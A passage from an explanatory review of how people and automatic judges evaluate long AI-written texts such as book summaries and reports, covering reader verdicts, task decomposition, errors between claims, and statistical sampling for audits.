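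At most five of the 130 summaries contained only claims that readers judged faithful. Readers marked 247 claims as unfaithful, and Kim and colleagues classified the 205 whose problem was clear. About 39% of these misdescribed a character's situation or a relationship, and 32% misdescribed an event. The rest concerned causes, characters' inner thoughts, or the book as a whole.

Readers could refute 37% of these claims directly. For example, one summary mentioned a character's "brief affair" with a man, but the book states that the two are married. Refuting another 50% required indirect reasoning. One summary said that a character named Dean stirred up tension with a palace server. No single sentence in the book ruled this out, but the reader rejected it because she understood the scene as one character protecting another.

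Searching for a name or phrase doesn't help much with claims like that. The verdicts are also hard for anyone else to check, because the readers' quotations often gave too little context for someone who hadn't read the book. GPT-4 Turbo did worse at judging claims from those quotations alone than from the whole book. A manager who hasn't read the book would probably have similar trouble reviewing an evaluator's work.

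In their comments, readers described problems that the claim scores didn't capture. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo tied on faithfulness, but readers complained about omissions more often with GPT-4 Turbo. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims but drew no more complaints about omissions than GPT-4 did. Depending on the model, between a third and two-thirds of summaries left out key events. These figures are probably too low, since readers wrote free-form comments and didn't list everything missing.

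A summary can also contain true claims that don't belong in it. One summary described the people the author thanked at the end of the book. Worse, another discussed themes of the digital age at length, although the story wasn't set in the modern world. The only apparent source for these themes was a list of the author's social media accounts on the last pages.

Readers also thought that some summaries gave too much space to the ending, but this was true of only about five of Claude 3 Opus's 24 summaries and two of GPT-4 Turbo's 26. Hicke and colleagues provide much stronger evidence, from newer models. They used an AI model to match each summary sentence to the chapters it described. On four novels that two people had also matched, the model's F1 score was 0.80. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are.)

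On a scale where 0 is the first chapter and 1 is the last, sentences in the human summaries had an average position of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small, but GPT 5.4's summaries also had a clear cluster of sentences about the final part of the book. The models emphasized endings more when they had the full text.

GPT 5.4 focused more on endings than the human writers did, but it left out fewer chapters (17%, compared with 22%). Some of the extra attention to endings may be justified, because endings resolve the plot and Wikipedia's editors don't necessarily get the balance right. An evaluator who only checked whether each part of the book appeared in the summary would miss this difference in emphasis.

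### How reliable the readers were

To test the verdicts, Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the books. The two readers of each book gave the same label to 91.3% of 115 claims, but kappa was only 0.621. The figures differ because most claims were faithful, which puts chance agreement at about 77%. The following invented breakdown, which reduces the four labels to two, would produce almost the same results:

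| | Second reader: faithful | Second reader: not faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reader: faithful** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **First reader: not faithful** | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | 100 | 15 | 115 |

The two readers agree on 105 of the 115 claims (91%). At least one of them objects to 20 claims, and both object to only 10 of those (50%). The 50% is more informative for someone who wants to know which claims are wrong. This sample covers only two books, so the real figure for the whole study could be quite different.

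The researchers also checked whether each reader labeled the same claim consistently. For five books, they compared the first and last summaries each reader judged and found 46 claims that appeared in both, worded differently. Readers gave the same label both times for all 46. This suggests they weren't careless, but claims that two models both include are likely to be prominent plot points, which are easier to judge. Agreement on all 46 claims is also statistically compatible with readers changing their minds about 6% of the time.

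Neither check can rule out errors of memory. The readers had read the books for pleasure, and the instructions said they shouldn't need to reread them to judge most claims. Suppose a summary says that a brother and sister made peace at their mother's funeral, when they actually did so three chapters later. A reader remembers only that they made peace, so she finds the funeral, quotes a friendly exchange, and marks the claim as faithful. She would give the same wrong verdict if the claim came up again, so the consistency check wouldn't catch it. A second reader with the same vague memory would agree with her.

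Looking for quotations must have corrected some mistakes of this kind. But a reader may stop searching for support when she finds a passage that seems to fit, and she may not search very hard if she already feels sure.

A better test would plant false claims in the list and measure how many the readers catch. *One Thousand and One Pairs*, a 2024 test of AI models, shows how to write them. Researchers asked people who had read a novel to write pairs of true and false claims about it. In one false claim, a woman marries an art broker despite her romantic ties with another man. In the novel, she marries the broker before she becomes involved with the other man. A reader with a good general memory of the plot could easily accept the false version.

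Mistakes in the original verdicts can also spread to later research. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) built a test from 22 of the FABLES books for *VeriTrail*, their method for checking claims automatically. Of the test's 734 claims, 48% repeated information that the original readers had judged faithful, so the researchers labelled those claims faithful without checking them again. If a reader misremembered the book and wrongly accepted a claim, an automatic judge that correctly rejects it will be marked wrong.

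### Asking the author

A story's writer usually knows it best. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine writers to judge AI summaries of 25 of their own unpublished short stories, which the models couldn't have seen in training. The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 on coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis. This took 5 to 10 minutes per story, compared with 60 to 90 minutes when the researchers read a story and reviewed its summaries themselves.

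Writers also know what they implied without stating. One story ends with its narrator on a mountain, feeling the cold settle into him, and a summary said that he decided to stay at the summit. The writer had meant the ending to imply that he died there, and marked the summary's version as an error. Another reader might not have noticed the error.

Knowing what they intended can also make writers poor judges of what is on the page. If most readers wouldn't realize that the narrator died, it isn't obvious that the summary should be penalized for missing it. A second evaluator can't settle the question, since nobody else knows what the writer intended.

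The writers' overall ratings were also lenient. The top mark for faithfulness meant that everything in the summary was correct, but when most of the writers later highlighted individual errors, they marked an average of 0.9 faithfulness errors in summaries that had received this mark. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other datasets, where people's verdicts on whole summaries follow the average quality of the sentences more closely than the quality of the worst sentence, although AI models judged the individual sentences in that study. People who know a story well therefore still need to check its summary piece by piece.

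These stories averaged about 4,300 tokens, roughly 1/28 the length of the FABLES books. A novelist might take longer to judge a summary, and might have forgotten details of a book they finished years ago. The supply of finished, unpublished novels whose authors would let an AI company's model process them is also limited.

### Judging coherence without reading the book

Evaluators can judge some qualities of a summary without knowing the source. In *SNAC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had people look for places where a summary stopped making sense as a story. In a summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, for example, a Mr. Darnay appears in court for treason with no explanation of who he is. An evaluator who hasn't read the novel can mark this as a problem, but she can't tell whether the trial went as described or whether the summary left out a more important scene.

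The researchers first asked three online workers to rate the overall coherence of each of 100 summaries from 1 to 5. For books, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.19, compared with 0.48 for short news summaries in an earlier study. The researchers then trained 11 workers to go through summaries a few sentences at a time, highlighting each error and choosing its type. Agreement on whether a segment contained a coherence error was 0.69.

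Some of that improvement probably came from the training and from replacing a five-point scale with a yes-or-no question. Agreement was also much lower on some types of error than others:

| Type of error | Agreement on the exact words (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Character appears without introduction | 0.69 |
| Abrupt change of scene | 0.30 |
| Contradiction within the summary | 0.13 |
| Reference to something not yet mentioned | 0.10 |

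Workers often marked slightly different words for the last two types, but agreement stayed low (0.21 and 0.22) even after the researchers allowed for this. The errors individual workers marked were usually real, but each worker missed many. Goyal and colleagues therefore kept every error that any of the three workers marked. A majority vote would have discarded most of the contradictions.

This method suited the models of 2022, whose book summaries read like disconnected lists of events, but it is less useful now. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people compared human-written summaries with those of five models from early 2026, using Chinese web novels and four other kinds of source. They rated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above the human writers for coherence, but below them for faithfulness and informativeness. An evaluation of coherence alone would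 have favoured those models without measuring their main weaknesses.

### How well automatic judges match readers

An automatic judge could check far more summaries than the FABLES readers did, if it were accurate enough. Kim and colleagues tested automatic judging on 723 claims about seven of the books. The readers had marked 69 of these claims as unfaithful. The test left out claims that readers had found partly supported or impossible to verify.

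| Judge | Evidence it received | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Passages found by a search program | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Readers' quotations | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whole book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 0.58 |

A judge that found 40 of the 69 unfaithful claims and raised 29 false alarms would have an F1 of 0.58 on unfaithful claims. Claude 3 Opus had an F1 of 0.96 on faithful claims, but that is easy to achieve when 90% of the claims are faithful. It was only slightly cheaper than the readers, at about $1.50 per claim compared with $1.65.

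The automatic judges did even worse on the short stories. When Subbiah and colleagues applied the FABLES method to them, it gave all three summarizing models an average faithfulness score of 0.99. The writers had given full marks for faithfulness to 44% of one model's summaries, 30% of another's and 8% of the third's.

Those results are more than two years old, and current models are far more capable. Metropolitansky and Larson found that VeriTrail beat the methods they compared it with on their version of FABLES. VeriTrail starts with the final summary and works back through any intermediate summaries to the book, selecting sentences that support or contradict each claim. A person can then review those sentences instead of searching the whole book. This should work best when a few sentences are enough to judge a claim, but recognizing many of the errors in FABLES required a wider understanding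 of the story.

The 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues is the best recent evidence that automatic judges and people reach similar overall conclusions. Across all five kinds of source, people ranked the human-written summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. When the same five models judged the summaries, excluding their own, they ranked the human-written one higher 70% to 95% of the time. Both groups also favoured the human writers on faithfulness.

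But two judges can agree about which writer is better even if they find different errors or miss the same ones. The human raters were also carefully screened. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test that required their scores to resemble an expert's, and the researchers later excluded people whose scores drifted too far from the others'. This screening probably removed some careless raters, but it also makes the high agreement among the rest less informative.

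No published study appears to have compared how well the latest models and human readers judge individual claims in summaries of new books. Current models may well match the readers, or catch errors that the readers missed, but the original FABLES test is no longer a fair way to find out. Newer models may have seen its books, which have been on sale for years, and its public verdicts in training. A new test would need recent books, people who have already read them, and some planted errors to show how often the readers are right.

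## Whether verdicts on the parts add up to a verdict on the whole

The FABLES readers could judge a summary because each had read the book. Another approach is to split a long work so that each evaluator judges only a small part and someone combines the verdicts. AI researchers call this task decomposition, and they hope it will let people supervise work that no single person has the time or knowledge to judge. Someone who can't evaluate a research report on climate policy, for example, may still be able to judge an answer to a smaller question, such as how much cutting food waste would help.

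The argument for decomposition has four premises:

1. The quality of the whole depends on parts that an evaluator can judge without seeing the rest.
2. Each part is easy enough for a person to judge correctly.
3. Combining the verdicts loses little information.
4. Mistakes in the lower verdicts don't accumulate on the way up.

If all four premises are true, a longer work needs more evaluators but not better ones. Scores built from content units depend on the same premises and are usually a simple average of the verdicts.

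### Judging a book summary in layers

Wu and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, gave the argument its fullest test. Their system split each book into passages and had a version of GPT-3 summarize each one. It then joined neighbouring summaries, summarized those, and repeated the process until one summary remained. A typical book needed four layers:

| Layer | What the model summarized | Number per book | Maximum length of each summary |
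|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Passages of about 600 tokens | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| Second | Groups of 10 to 13 passage summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| Third | Groups of up to 8 second-layer summaries | A few | 384 tokens |
| Top | The third-layer summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

Evaluators chose the better of alternative summaries at one point in this tree, and the model learned from their choices. They judged each summary only against the text it summarized. Above the bottom layer, that text was a set of AI-written summaries, so evaluators at those layers did not look at the book.

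People took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to write a summary of it. The cost estimate is based on the fact that this is over 50 times as long as one task in the tree. Each judgment takes much less time, but judging the summaries for a whole book does not. An evaluator needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it, so a single comparison for each of the 200 passages would take 13 hours. The method still saved time because a model can learn from a few judgments on each of many books. Someone who had to approve one particular summary could divide the work among many people, but would not reduce the total by much.

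Wu and colleagues tested whether the local verdicts had produced good summaries of whole books by having two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020. These readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two AI-written summaries was better, compared with about 50% by chance. They gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, and over 15% a 5. People who saw only fragments had therefore trained a model to write some respectable summaries of entire books.

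On average, though, the summaries were far worse than human-written ones, and their scores for the whole book were lower than scores for any single layer. Readers complained that the model confused characters and listed events without conveying the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues had no model trained on whole-book judgments for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall came from decomposition and how much from the limits of GPT-3.

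### When a part depends on the rest

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model, which was given only the passage, summarized it as a marriage proposal. An evaluator with the same passage could reasonably approve this summary because the passage, though short and easy to read, doesn't contain the information she needs.

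A clue in a mystery is harder to handle. Suppose chapter 2 mentions that the gardener is left-handed, and chapter 30 reveals that this identifies him as the killer. The evaluator of chapter 2 would be right to prefer a summary that leaves out such a minor detail. By chapter 30 the detail is missing from every summary, so the solution appears without the clue that supports it.

Wu and colleagues also describe themes that a book builds up through many small details. Suppose two sisters come to resent each other through one slight per chapter. Each slight is too minor for its chapter's summary, so the resentment never reaches the higher-level summaries, although it may be what the book is about. More careful evaluators wouldn't help, because nobody has made a mistake. Similarly, if each of a research report's 12 chapters relies on one small study, each evaluator might note a minor weakness,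 while a reader of the whole report would see that none of the evidence is strong.

Judging a translation sentence by sentence can miss enough to change the verdict. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare human and machine translations of Chinese news. Leaving out ties, the translators thought the human version conveyed the meaning better in 46% of comparisons between single sentences, which isn't reliably different from half. When they compared whole articles, which averaged eight sentences, the figure was 58%. In one article, the machine called the same app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", an error that a person who sees only one sentence can't detect. Such errors were likely because the system translated each sentence separately. The study also had only a few raters, who often disagreed.

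Adding up scores for the parts can also work fairly well. Grundkiewicz and colleagues found that the average of a translation's sentence scores reasonably approximated its overall score, provided that evaluators could see the whole document throughout. Most of what makes a news translation good or bad probably lies within its sentences. But each evaluator gave both kinds of score, so the match shows only that each was consistent, and they could have missed the same problems both times.

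Combining the verdicts with a formula can also lose information. In the translation study by Kim and colleagues, a document's score was the average of its passage scores, and documents patched together from several systems scored no lower than consistent ones (86.9 out of 100, compared with 86.1). The 14 automatic measures they tested didn't score the patched-together documents lower either.

### Errors between claims

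The 400-claim report contains 400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 79,800 pairs of claims, and any pair might conflict. Checking each claim against its source takes 20 hours at three minutes per claim, but comparing every pair would take 222 hours at ten seconds per pair.

Dividing the report among several people leaves most pairs of claims unchecked. If eight evaluators take 50 claims each, each sees 1,225 pairs, for a total of 9,800. Nobody sees both claims in the other 70,000 pairs. One evaluator would get the clinic's 1,200 patients on page 3, and another would get its 2,100 patients on page 35. Both figures would pass if each matched its cited source.

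Most pairs concern unrelated subjects, so sorting the claims by subject first would reduce the work. With 40 subjects of ten claims each, only 1,800 pairs share a subject, and comparing them would take five hours. This would catch the conflict between the two patient figures, but not a staffing plan that is too small for the number of patients. Some conflicts involve three claims, such as a number of clinics, an average number of patients per clinic, and a total that doesn't match. The report has over ten million sets of three claims.

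Claims can also mislead together without contradicting each other. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, whose partner Mike was violent towards her. She left him and later went out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event in the summary happened.

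Zheng and colleagues used an AI model to rewrite 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes with the events in the wrong order. They measured how often automatic judges scored the correct summary above the reordered one. FActScore, which checks each claim separately, did so 50% of the time using the small model GPT-4o mini, the same as guessing. The same model reached 64% when it judged the whole text at once. A method that checked the claims and then separately checked their order reached 65%.

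Current models would probably do better at judging whole texts or the order of events. But a stronger model wouldn't fix a method that checks each claim only on its own, because reordering doesn't change the claims. The researchers created these errors deliberately, but ordinary summaries often put events in the wrong order too. FABLES readers criticized the chronology of at least a third of each model's summaries.

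### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research organization Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a text by checking separate steps of an argument for it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

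Each judge saw one step, such as a smaller claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step. The main claim passed only if every step did, so one weak step was enough to reject it. The experiment produced 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, about half of them for false claims:

| What the argument contained | Steps per argument | Approved claims that were true | True claims approved | Correct verdicts |
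|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 1 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 4.2 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Judges who saw part of an argument did better than those who saw only the claim, but the improvement depends on the passing marks, which Ought chose for each row after seeing the results. Other choices lowered the bottom row from 69% to as little as 55%, and rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time. The difference between the bottom two rows may also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that splitting an argument further helps.

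The rule that judges must approve every step may explain why so many true claims failed. If judges approve each sound step 80% of the time, independently of the others, a sound four-step argument passes only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A more lenient rule would let more false claims through.

Ought also looked at why false claims passed. Nine passed under one choice of passing mark, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that an important piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that he discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But he was excited about its artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument connected his excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because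 the rules allowed only quotations and there was nothing to quote.

Some true claims failed because no short quotation could support them. In one film review, a paragraph describes a series of small humiliations that the main character suffers. The paragraph as a whole gives a favourable impression of the film, but no single sentence does.

The task in this experiment was probably easier than it would usually be, because Ought's employees wrote the claims, chose ones that suited this kind of argument, and worked from reviews about a page long.

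### Mistakes that build up or share a cause

In a summary tree, a mistake near the bottom can pass every later check. If a passage summary wrongly says that a man proposed marriage, a chapter summary that repeats the claim is faithful to its input and deserves full marks. If each of the four layers distorts 5% of the facts it receives, and later layers never correct them, evaluators would rate every layer 95% faithful, but only 81% of the facts in the final summary would be right (0.95⁴). If each layer distorts 10%, only 66% would be right.

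Poor work in the lower layers also makes the upper ones harder to judge. Wu and colleagues found that evaluators agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

Combining verdicts can go wrong even if each one is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Ten papers that each provide some evidence that it is safe may look like a strong case, but they may all be wrong if they depend on the same unnoticed assumption.

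Whether the parts can fail independently can make an enormous difference to the verdict on the whole. Suppose a report's conclusion fails only if all ten of its supporting studies are wrong, and evaluators correctly give each study a 20% chance of being wrong. If the studies are independent, the conclusion has a 1 in 10 million chance of failing (0.2¹⁰). If they all use the same survey, and the only risk is that the survey is faulty, the chance is 20%. An evaluator who sees only one study can't tell which calculation applies.

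Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that existing methods for splitting up difficult judgments don't handle shared uncertainty well. They also expect some parts to remain hard to judge, such as how much a particular experiment matters to the conclusion. They still think decomposition is useful wherever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of the research they have in mind.

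### Giving evaluators more than one part

One remedy is to pass earlier context forward. Wu and colleagues gave the model and the evaluators as many summaries of preceding sections as would fit. Early tests showed that this helped the model, but it didn't prevent errors like the misread "hand". It also can't reveal that a clue will matter later, because the summaries cover only earlier sections.

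Evaluators could also use the lower summaries as a guide while still judging against the book. Wu and colleagues would have preferred this, but their models could take in only a little text at a time. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* provides some evidence that models write better summaries with access to the source. In a manual check of summaries of one novel, 59% of claims were correct when the model had merged only lower summaries, and 73% when it also had relevant passages from the book. The percentages suggest about 22 claims per summary, so the difference may be only three claims. An automatic comparison with human-written summaries of 194 books also favoured adding passages, but only slightly (45.6 compared with 42.2 out of 100). Replacing the lower summaries with passages made the results worse, perhaps because the passages gave too much space to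 minor details.

Themes and clues require splitting the work differently. Wu and colleagues gave their model a question about the book and told it, at every step, to answer the question or keep any relevant information. They judged that the results correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. An evaluator could similarly ask whether the sisters' relationship got worse in each chapter. But someone has to suspect the theme first, and the model has to process the whole book again for each question.

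A model could also learn to choose each question based on earlier answers. After it reached the solution of the mystery, its next question could be where the book first mentioned the gardener's left hand. Wu and colleagues outlined such a procedure but didn't build it, and they doubted it would solve every problem with thinly spread themes.

Evaluators can judge the whole as well as the parts. In *Evalet* (2025), a study of a tool for reviewing AI outputs, people found more problems they could act on when the tool divided the outputs into fragments. But they also reported losing sight of structure and coherence, so they valued the version that showed whole outputs.

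Even for short answers, neither judging the whole answer nor splitting it into claims is always more accurate. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared the two approaches using four AI judges. On one set of questions, judging whole answers was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate, with most of the gap on partly supported answers. On a second set, it was 2 to 7 points more accurate. On a third, splitting was at least as accurate for every judge.

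The easiest remedy may be to add a question about consistency to the evaluation form. When Kim and colleagues asked people directly, they could usually spot the patchwork translations, but these people were comparing two versions of the same six passages side by side. Someone evaluating a 40-page report has only one version, so inconsistencies would probably be harder to spot.

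## Checking a random sample instead of everything

An evaluator would need 20 hours to check all 400 claims in the report against their sources. In two hours she can check 40. If she picks them at random, so that every claim is equally likely to be chosen, she can estimate how common errors are in the whole report. But she still won't know which of the other 360 claims are wrong.

### Estimating an error rate and finding an error

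To estimate the total number of errors, she multiplies the number in her sample by ten, because she checked a tenth of the claims. Suppose the report has eight errors and she recognizes every error she checks. About 43% of the time her sample contains none, so she estimates zero. About 39% of the time it contains one, so she estimates ten. Otherwise it contains two or more, and she estimates at least 20. Over many samples the estimates average eight, but a single estimate can be far off.

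The chance that her sample contains at least one error is one minus the chance that all eight fall among the 360 claims she didn't check:

1 − (360/400 × 359/399 × … × 353/393) = 0.57

Her chance of checking one particular error is just the share of claims she checks, which is 10%.

| Claims checked | Hours | Chance of checking at least one of the eight errors | Chance of checking one particular error |
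|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 57% | 10% |
| 124 | 6.2 | 95% | 31% |
| 200 | 10 | Over 99% | 50% |
| 380 | 19 | 100% | 95% |

Sampling can save a lot of work if any error is enough to send the report back, but it saves almost none if the evaluator has to find the one wrong cost figure that the main recommendation depends on.

### When the sample contains no errors

Finding no errors in a random sample limits how high the report's error rate is likely to be, though the report may still contain errors. If a share p of the claims is wrong, a random sample of n claims contains no errors with a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the error rate were higher than that, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

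If all 40 claims in a random sample are correct, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 7.5%, or fewer than 30 errors in a report of 400 claims. The exact limit for a report of this size is slightly lower. To lower the limit to 2%, she needs 150 correct claims by the rule of three, or 124 if she accounts for the size of the report.

Auditors use the same arithmetic. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US public companies, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a company's controls may be satisfied if a sample of 60 items has no failures (3 ÷ 60 = 5%). If the sample has two or more failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is too high.

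A random sample can be large enough to support a study's overall conclusions but too small to show that the results for any one system are reliable. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) studied 40 software systems, using AI agents for much of the analysis and people to check their output. The reviewers checked the smaller steps in full, but for the two largest they checked a random sample of up to 40 items per system. If all 40 items from one system were correct, that system's error rate could still be as high as 7.5%. If all 1,600 items across the 40 systems were correct, the error rate for the whole collection could be no higher than about 0.2%.

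### Judging half of each summary

In LongEval, Krishna and colleagues tested whether judging only some of a summary's clauses gives similar scores to judging all of them. They took all the clause judgments, kept a random subset for each summary, and compared the resulting scores with the full ones. With half the judgments, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.78 and 0.89. Ignoring ties, this means 89% to 94% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. The abstract reports only the 0.89 correlation.

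The standard deviation of scores from different evaluators was also 30% to 40% higher. This is about what chance would produce, since halving a random sample raises the standard deviation of its average by 41%. For the biomedical articles, scores varied more among evaluators who judged 30% or fewer of the clauses than among evaluators who gave each summary a single score. Halving the judgments also doesn't halve the work, because most evaluators thought they had to read the whole source first.

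Ranking summaries is easier than certifying one because the differences are usually larger. Suppose one 400-claim report has 40 errors and another has 120. An evaluator who checks 40 random claims from each will rank them correctly about 99% of the time. If she checks 40 claims from a report of the same length with eight errors, she has only a 57% chance of finding an error. People who rank systems can also average over many summaries, while someone approving a summary has only that one.

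Krishna and colleagues warned that partial judging might miss problems in summaries with very few errors, but thought this didn't matter in 2023 because summaries then had many errors. The problem matters more now. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public summarization test from October 2026 in which the latest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. If those rates are the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim, at least four in five summaries had none. Partial judging would give all of those summaries a perfect score, and would give the same score to some of the flawed ones.

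### Checking more where errors are likely

An evaluator who suspects that some claims are riskier than others can divide them into groups, called strata, and sample each group separately. She then estimates the overall error rate by weighting each group's error rate by the group's size.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used this method on AI-written answers to questions about heart disease. One AI model had checked the claims against medical guidelines, and a stronger model rechecked 300 that it had accepted. The stronger model disputed 11 of them. A doctor then reviewed all 11, along with 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. She or he found errors in 3 of the 11 disputed claims (27.3%) and in 2 of the 89 others (2.2%):

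(11/300 × 27.3%) + (289/300 × 2.2%) = 3.2%

Disputed claims made up 11% of the doctor's sample but less than 4% of the 300, so the estimate differs from the 5% that a simple count of 5 errors in 100 claims would have given. The estimate is still rough because it rests on only five errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 6.7%.

The best way to divide the checks depends on their purpose. Suppose an automatic checker flags 40 claims in the 400-claim report as risky, and these contain five of the eight errors. The evaluator can check 40 claims in all:

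| Claims she checks | Errors found, on average | Chance of finding at least one | Typical error in her estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from the whole report | 0.8 | 57% | 8.4 |
| 12 flagged, 28 others | 1.7 | 88% | 6.8 |
| 20 flagged, 20 others | 2.7 | 98% | 7.4 |
| All 40 flagged | 5.0 | 100% | No estimate for the rest |

Checking all the flagged claims finds the most errors but reveals nothing about the other 360. The 12–28 split gives the most accurate estimate of the total, though with a true total of eight, a typical error of 6.8 is still very large. This split comes from Neyman allocation, a standard formula that makes the number of checks in each group proportional to

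size of group × √[error rate × (1 − error rate)]

The formula assigns more checks to groups that are large or whose claims vary in quality. But it requires the error rates the evaluator is trying to measure, so she has to guess them, perhaps from an automatic checker's confidence.

Bad guesses can make the estimate worse than it would be without the formula. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems. People had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer, so the researchers could compare estimates from samples with the full results. They grouped answers by automatic score and moved human checks towards the groups where the scores suggested more uncertainty. This improved the estimates for 13 systems compared with sampling every group at the same rate. The change in squared error ranged from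 a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. For one of the systems whose estimate got worse, the automatic scores rated a group of answers as almost certainly supported, so the formula cut the human checks in that group from 25 to five, even though people had found support for only 77% of those answers.

Sampling all the groups at the same rate is safer and still helps. On three sets of human preferences, ignoring the automatic scores produced squared errors 7% to 62% larger than equal-rate sampling did. Another safeguard is to choose some texts at random. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tests a method that mostly picks texts where a model predicts errors, but picks 10% uniformly at random for stability.

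The savings from targeted sampling vary widely. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), people rated explanations of what individual neurons in an AI model respond to. Sampling the more informative examples more often required about 30 times fewer human ratings than uniform sampling to reach a similar error. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human ratings an evaluation needs when an AI judge also rates every item. If the AI ratings account for 70% of the variation in human ratings, 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings estimate the average as precisely as 200 human ratings alone. Targeting adds much less in Kim's examples, where giving more of the human ratings to items on which the AI judge is less reliable saves at most a further 12.9%.

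Reviewing the riskiest items also doesn't necessarily reduce harm. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed for 144 reviews. Choosing answers at random left 80% of the wrong ones unreviewed. Choosing by risk left about 60%, close to the minimum possible with 144 reviews and 360 wrong answers. But many of the reviewed answers had no simple correction, so 88% of the wrong answers would have stayed wrong. Adding severity and ease of correction to the ranking reduced this to 72%, mostly by catching simple errors such as wrong numbers. None of the answers that misstated the scope of a finding were in the first 20% of that ranking.

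### Accepting or rejecting the whole report

Factories have long used samples to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the US military applied the method to bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have used them all up. The method is meant for deciding whether to accept a batch, not for estimating its quality.

A simple rule for the 400-claim report would be to check 40 random claims and accept the report only if all of them are correct. The rule treats reports of different quality as follows:

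| Errors in the report | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 28 | 5% |

*Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) used a similar rule for the final audit of its AI-generated datasets. The dataset builders checked 50 random examples from each dataset and rechecked the whole dataset if they found any error. A large dataset with errors in 2% of its examples would still pass this audit 36% of the time.

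The evaluator can also decide how many claims to check as she goes, which is called sequential sampling. Suppose she rejects the report as soon as she finds an error and accepts it after 124 correct claims. If the report has eight errors, she checks only 43 claims on average and still has the same 95% chance of rejecting it. She has to check all 124 if the report has no errors.

Stopping early is riskier when she is estimating an error rate. If she recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every claim and stops when it looks good, her final interval will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time, because each recalculation is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Statisticians have developed intervals that stay valid however often someone looks. *RiLACS* (2021) uses them to audit elections, drawing ballots one at a time and certifying the result once the interval rules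 out a different one. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, adapt them to company accounts. Their auditor is more likely to pick large transactions and ones that an AI system scores as suspicious, and stops when the interval is narrow enough. One version of the method learns to ignore the AI system's scores if they turn out to be uninformative.

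Under the PCAOB standard, financial auditors should also examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as a transaction large enough to make the accounts misleading by itself. For the 400-claim report, the evaluator might identify 20 claims that the main recommendation depends on, check all of them, and use her other 20 checks on a random sample of the rest. She would then be certain to check the main cost figure, which a random sample of 40 claims would have only a 10% chance of including.

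According to the same standard, auditors can't find missing transactions by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, they can sample shipping documents and look for each shipment in the accounts. An evaluator looking for omissions could similarly pick important findings at random from the sources and check whether the report mentions them.

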